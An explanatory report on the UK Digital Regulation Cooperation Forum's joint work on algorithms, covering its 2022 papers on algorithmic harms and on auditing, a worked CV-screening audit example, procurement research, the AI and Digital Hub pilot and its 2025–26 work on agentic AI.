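AI has raised the same choice between coordinating existing regulators and creating something new. Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the AI Council, a government advisory committee, told the Lords inquiry in 2021 that the UK had to decide whether to keep regulating AI sector by sector. She said each regulator was tackling problems such as bias and discrimination narrowly, although these problems cut across sectors. Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, saw a "huge void in regulation".

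In July 2022 the government published proposals for governing AI. Parkinson told peers that coordination between regulators was likely to become a major issue as ministers developed the proposals. He cited a report by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which had also found a need for more coordination. The institute suggested that regulators pool resources to prepare for AI.

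Relying on existing regulators works best when a company uses AI for something they already oversee. If a bank uses it to turn down loan applications, the FCA knows the bank and the ICO knows the rules on personal data. Responsibility is less clear when a developer trains one general-purpose model and sells access to banks, hospitals and advertisers. Each regulator could examine the model's use in its own area, but perhaps none would have the power to require safety tests before its release. Better cooperation would not give them that power, so Parliament would have to legislate.

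In March 2023 the government published a White Paper that left AI regulation to existing regulators and proposed no new legislation at first. In December 2026 the UK still had no general AI law.

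## The forum's work on algorithms

The DRCF workplan of March 2021, published two years before the government's AI White Paper, committed the forum's members to joint work on algorithms. They would work out where their aims and problems overlapped, hold events with outside experts, and publish a report on the tools they needed to assess and audit algorithms. They also hoped to spare companies from repeating similar impact assessments for different regulators.

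According to the DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022), the regulators held more than 20 events with academics, companies and government. On 28 April 2022 they published two discussion papers, one on the benefits and harms of algorithms and the other on auditing them. They had promised a report in the fourth quarter in their workplan, so if they meant the financial year, they were about a month late.

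Denham had left office five months before the papers came out. Much of the work took place while she led the ICO, but four regulators wrote the papers jointly, so the papers are not evidence of her own views. Each opens with a note that its purpose is to encourage debate and that readers should not take it as any member's current or future policy.

In September 2021 Denham told Parliament that the ICO had gathered regulators to look for common principles for scrutinising algorithms. It is unclear whether she meant the DRCF. The forum's algorithm project had much the same purpose, and the ICO was taking part in it at the time. But the DRCF workplan also mentions an AI and Data Science Regulatory Capacity Working Group, in which the forum's members worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the government's Office for AI. That group dealt with sharing skills, which doesn't fit Denham's description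 very well. Denham credited the ICO with bringing the regulators together, which is weak evidence that she meant a separate group led by the ICO.

### Benefits and harms

The first paper, the DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms*, defines algorithmic processing as the processing of data, personal or not, by automated systems. The definition covers both machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from examples, and simpler statistical models. The regulators warned against ignoring the simpler models, citing the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to decide A-level grades in 2020. They were also interested in how organisations collect the data and what people do with the results.

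The regulators began with internal workshops, where they agreed on broad priorities such as protecting people from harm and promoting competition. They then sorted the benefits and harms of algorithms into six areas of shared interest, and asked academics, companies, consumer groups and others to comment on a summary. The paper therefore brings together existing research and expert opinion, and does not measure how common each harm is. The six areas, with an example of a harm in each, were:

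- **Transparency.** Credit reference agencies used people's data to build marketing products, which went beyond the purposes originally agreed. The ICO took enforcement action against them.
- **Fairness.** Recruitment software penalised job applications from women.
- **Access to information, products, services and rights.** A study of Facebook found that women saw fewer adverts for careers in science and technology. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the system kept costs down and women were more expensive to advertise to.
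- **Resilience.** Criminals could corrupt the data that a bank uses to train its fraud detector, so that it misses fraud.
- **Individual autonomy.** Some websites push people into buying by exaggerating how little stock or time is left.
- **Healthy competition.** Two sellers of posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other, and set up their pricing software to carry out the agreement.

A case from US healthcare shows how an algorithm can be unfair without anyone intending it. The algorithm chose which patients to refer to specialist programmes, using the yearly cost of each patient's care as a measure of risk. Black patients had lower costs on average than white patients with the same chronic conditions, so the algorithm was less likely to refer them. Removing race from the data would not have solved this, because the costs would still have differed.

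The same technique can also help some people and harm others. With personalised pricing, poorer customers might pay less for some products but more for home insurance because they live where burglaries are common.

The regulators drew six main conclusions. They found that algorithms bring many benefits, which responsible innovation can increase. Some harm is deliberate, but much may come from organisations that don't understand the systems they use. Buyers often know little about an algorithm's origins and limitations. People affected by an algorithm may not know it exists, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The regulators also admitted that their own understanding of the risks was limited.

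The forum also concluded that a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an algorithm's output, is not a foolproof safeguard. Suppose a bank employee checks a hundred automated loan refusals a day. If the system usually seems right, she may start approving its decisions without reading the files, a habit that researchers call automation bias. She may also lose concentration, or not understand the system's accuracy figures. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and an employee who approves everything does not provide the meaningful review that the law requires.

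### Three ways to audit an algorithm

A company usually knows far more about its algorithms than its customers or regulators do. The second paper, the DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), considers how audits could narrow that gap and divides them into governance, empirical and technical audits.

A governance audit checks whether an organisation has suitable rules for using an algorithm and follows them. The auditor reads impact assessments and other records, and finds out who oversees the system and how closely. This can reveal a missing safeguard, but an organisation with excellent records may still have a biased algorithm.

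An empirical audit compares what goes into a system with what comes out. Auditors can sometimes do this without the company's help, for example by creating fake users. The Advertising Standards Authority used this method to find out whether children were seeing online gambling adverts. An empirical audit can reveal a bad outcome, but generally not what caused it or how to fix it.

A technical audit examines a system's data, its code and the goal its developers set for it. It has the best chance of finding the cause of a problem, but it takes time and expertise and requires access that companies may be reluctant to give. It can also miss problems that arise only in real use, because test conditions rarely match real ones exactly.

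### An illustration: screening CVs

Applying the three types to one invented system makes them easier to compare. An employer uses software to score CVs and interviews only the applicants with high scores. The software learned from the CVs of people the employer had already hired.

A governance auditor would ask whether the employer assessed the risks before using the software, and whether recruiters can interview someone with a low score. If the records show that recruiters can do this but did so only twice in 2,000 applications, that suggests they are relying on the scores too much, though it doesn't show that the scores are unfair.

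An empirical auditor would look at the software's results. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the software selected 200 men and 120 women, the selection rates would be 20% and 12%. The women's rate would be 60% of the men's, and under the "four-fifths" guideline used in US recruitment, anything below 80% is a warning sign. The men might have been better qualified, however, so the auditor could also submit pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant captained a men's or a women's football team. If the CV with the women's team repeatedly scored lower, qualifications could not be the reason.

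A technical auditor might then discover that the employer had mostly hired men, and that the software had learned to favour words that appear more often in men's CVs. The developer could use this finding to correct the software. But an auditor who looked only at the code and data would not learn that recruiters almost never questioned the scores.

Two cases in the DRCF's paper show how much an audit's findings depend on what the auditor agrees to examine. Pymetrics, which sells candidate-screening software, arranged a joint audit with researchers at Northeastern University, who made sure they could report publicly. They found some bias, but also that the software delivered the fairness guarantees Pymetrics had claimed and met the four-fifths guideline. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the audit firm ORCAA and then said the audit had found no bias. According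 to reports, HireVue and ORCAA had agreed to examine only one use of the software, and the audit did not cover assessments that used facial analysis.

Even a thorough audit can quickly go out of date, because developers may retrain a machine learning system weekly or even daily, and each update can introduce new bias. Auditors can also disagree about what is fair. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, but the developer rejected the finding using a different definition of fairness. Many statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a system can pass one test and fail another.

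### The audit market and the regulators' role

The regulators interviewed 14 experts and held workshops with academics, campaigners and companies about the audit market. People in the industry feared a "wild west" in which anyone could sell audits of any quality. Auditors had few specific rules or standards to follow outside highly regulated fields such as health and aviation. The regulators concluded that without agreed standards, an audit could offer advice but not assurance.

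Independent researchers struggled to get access to systems. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected data from the site to study political disinformation. Commercial auditors got access more easily because the companies they audited hired them, but this also gave them a reason not to criticise those companies. The regulators compared this to the credit ratings market before the 2007–2008 financial crash. When an audit revealed harm, the people affected often had no clear way to seek redress.

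Most of the forum's members could already examine algorithms during investigations, but some experts doubted that regulators could ever audit enough systems themselves. The regulators suggested six roles they could play in supporting other auditors. One concerned regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The DRCF invited comments until 8 June 2022 and received 31 responses, from individuals and from organisations including Meta, Microsoft, the consumer group Which? and the BBC.

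| Possible role for regulators | Drawback the regulators saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how outside audits can help show compliance | Companies may have less freedom to try new kinds of audit | General support |
| Give auditors guidance on methods and reporting | Guidance may be too vague or fail to keep up with new harms | General support, with concerns about the burden |
| Help standards bodies turn legal requirements into tests | Some requirements may not suit a test | General support, but several feared that companies would manipulate the tests |
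| Provide secure ways to share information with regulators | The information may be poor | Many opposed, mainly over security and commercial secrets |
| Accredit auditors | Secret audits may still weaken accountability | Generally positive, but several warned about cost |
| Expand the use of sandboxes | Companies may have to approach several regulators | Positive, if sandboxes are cheap and easy to use |

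The opposition to sharing information shows a weakness in relying on private auditors. If an auditor finds that the CV software discriminates against women but only the employer sees the report, the ICO may never find out.

Most respondents supported the two papers. Some wanted more about the effects of algorithms on workers and the environment, and others disputed the suggestion that social media algorithms may be polarising society. Several warned that too much transparency could help people cheat the systems. The most common request was for help in understanding what the law required, which the papers could not provide because they were written for discussion and deliberately avoided stating policy. More than one respondent also wanted joint guidance or statements where the regulators' rules appeared to conflict.

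### What the regulators did next

In 2022–23 the forum planned to share lessons about auditing among its members, study the role of outside auditors, and research how organisations buy algorithms. For the research on buying, it held two workshops in autumn 2022 with 23 buyers and vendors. *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, which the forum published in March 2023, reports that some buyers did not know enough to question what they were buying. Vendors had been asked, for example, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" Vendors held back information to protect commercial secrets, and some complained that competitors quoted only their most flattering performance figures.

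In *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, Sanchez-Graells cautioned that the workshops were a small sample, but found the results worrying enough to call for much stronger action than the government's AI White Paper proposed. That seems fair, because even two workshops show that an employer could buy the CV software without knowing what to ask about it, though they can't establish how many buyers lack that knowledge.

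The regulators were also building their own expertise. The DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) reports that Ofcom had close to 50 data science and machine learning experts by September that year, and had tried out a method for assessing age-estimation software. The forum had begun to research audit firms as well, partly because some members expected to use them in investigations.

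The forum's work on algorithms created no new obligations for companies. Individual regulators handled enforcement using their own powers. The ICO audited AI systems and took action against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, while the CMA investigated how Amazon and Google dealt with fake reviews. The Clearview and fake review investigations were both under way in 2021, so the discussion papers cannot have prompted them. The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, also came before the papers, in 2020.

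The clearest example of binding audits was the CMA's case on Google's cookies, which involved all three types. The trustee's checks on Google's internal processes were a governance audit, and the tests of how the new tools affected publishers' revenue were an empirical audit. Google also had to check that the tools worked as intended, which the DRCF counted as part of a technical audit. But the obligations came from the CMA's powers under competition law, and Google had accepted them two months before the forum's paper described them.

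### The AI and Digital Hub

In April 2024 the forum launched its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot offering companies free, informal advice on new products that raised questions for at least two of the four regulators. This was closer to what respondents had asked for in 2022, although the advice was not binding.

According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the Hub received 30 applications. It gave nine organisations full responses and partly helped another 11. The rest did not meet the criteria or dropped out, for example by not replying. The forum also published eight anonymous case studies so that other companies could learn from the advice.

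The regulators had aimed to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. One main cause was that some companies did not know enough about the rules to ask a clear question, and some of the regulators' own guidance was still in development. The other was that every regulator involved had to approve the advice through its own procedures, and they differed in how much risk they would accept. Sharing early drafts helped them find disagreements sooner.

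The pilot cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up. That is about £63,000 for each of the 20 organisations it helped, though the figure includes marketing and evaluation, and the case studies may have helped others. The Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, which evaluated the pilot for the forum, found that companies had gained confidence and a better understanding of the rules. One company made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. The evidence for these benefits comes largely from a small number of participants. The evaluators recommended a modest expansion, with simpler applications, more flexible deadlines and short projects on particular topics.

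### AI agents

In October 2025, the forum replaced the pilot with a Thematic Innovation Hub, which concentrates on one topic at a time. The hub's first topic was agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions and take actions without a person prompting each step.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find cheaper home insurance. The agent might send her personal details to ten insurers, choose a policy and pay for it. The ICO would be concerned with the use of her details, the FCA with the sale of insurance, and the CMA with whether the agent favoured insurers that paid its developer. If the policy turned out to be unsuitable, she might not know which regulator to ask for help.

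The DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) asked companies and others what problems agentic AI systems raised. FIN's *DRCF calls for views on Agentic AI and regulatory challenges* (2025) noted that the DRCF did not intend to give advice or guidance in reply. The DRCF planned roundtables in London and Edinburgh for February 2026. In March, more than 200 people attended its second annual conference, the Responsible AI Forum.

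On 31 March 2026 the forum published *The Future of Agentic AI*, which carried a similar warning to the 2022 papers that it did not represent policy. According to the law firm Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*, all four regulators agreed that existing UK law applies to AI agents. Companies must therefore follow that law even though there are no special rules for agents. MLex's *Closer coordination on agentic AI adoption, risks sought by UK digital regulators* (2026) reports that the forum planned to seek more views from industry and develop a coordinated framework.

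Joint sandboxes, which the regulators had raised in 2022, could give companies more practical help. A company could test its insurance agent with the ICO and the FCA together and find conflicts between their rules before launch. In IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk based approach to agentic AI*, Kathleen McGrath of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a policy research group, pointed to the coordinated sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires. She suggested the DRCF could lead experiments involving financial, competition and online safety regulators too.

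In June 2026 the forum called for views on the risks consumers would accept in return for the benefits of generative and agentic AI. The call closed on 2 September. The DRCF's *Call for Input* (2026) says the responses may inform webinars, roundtables and the Responsible AI Forum in 2027.
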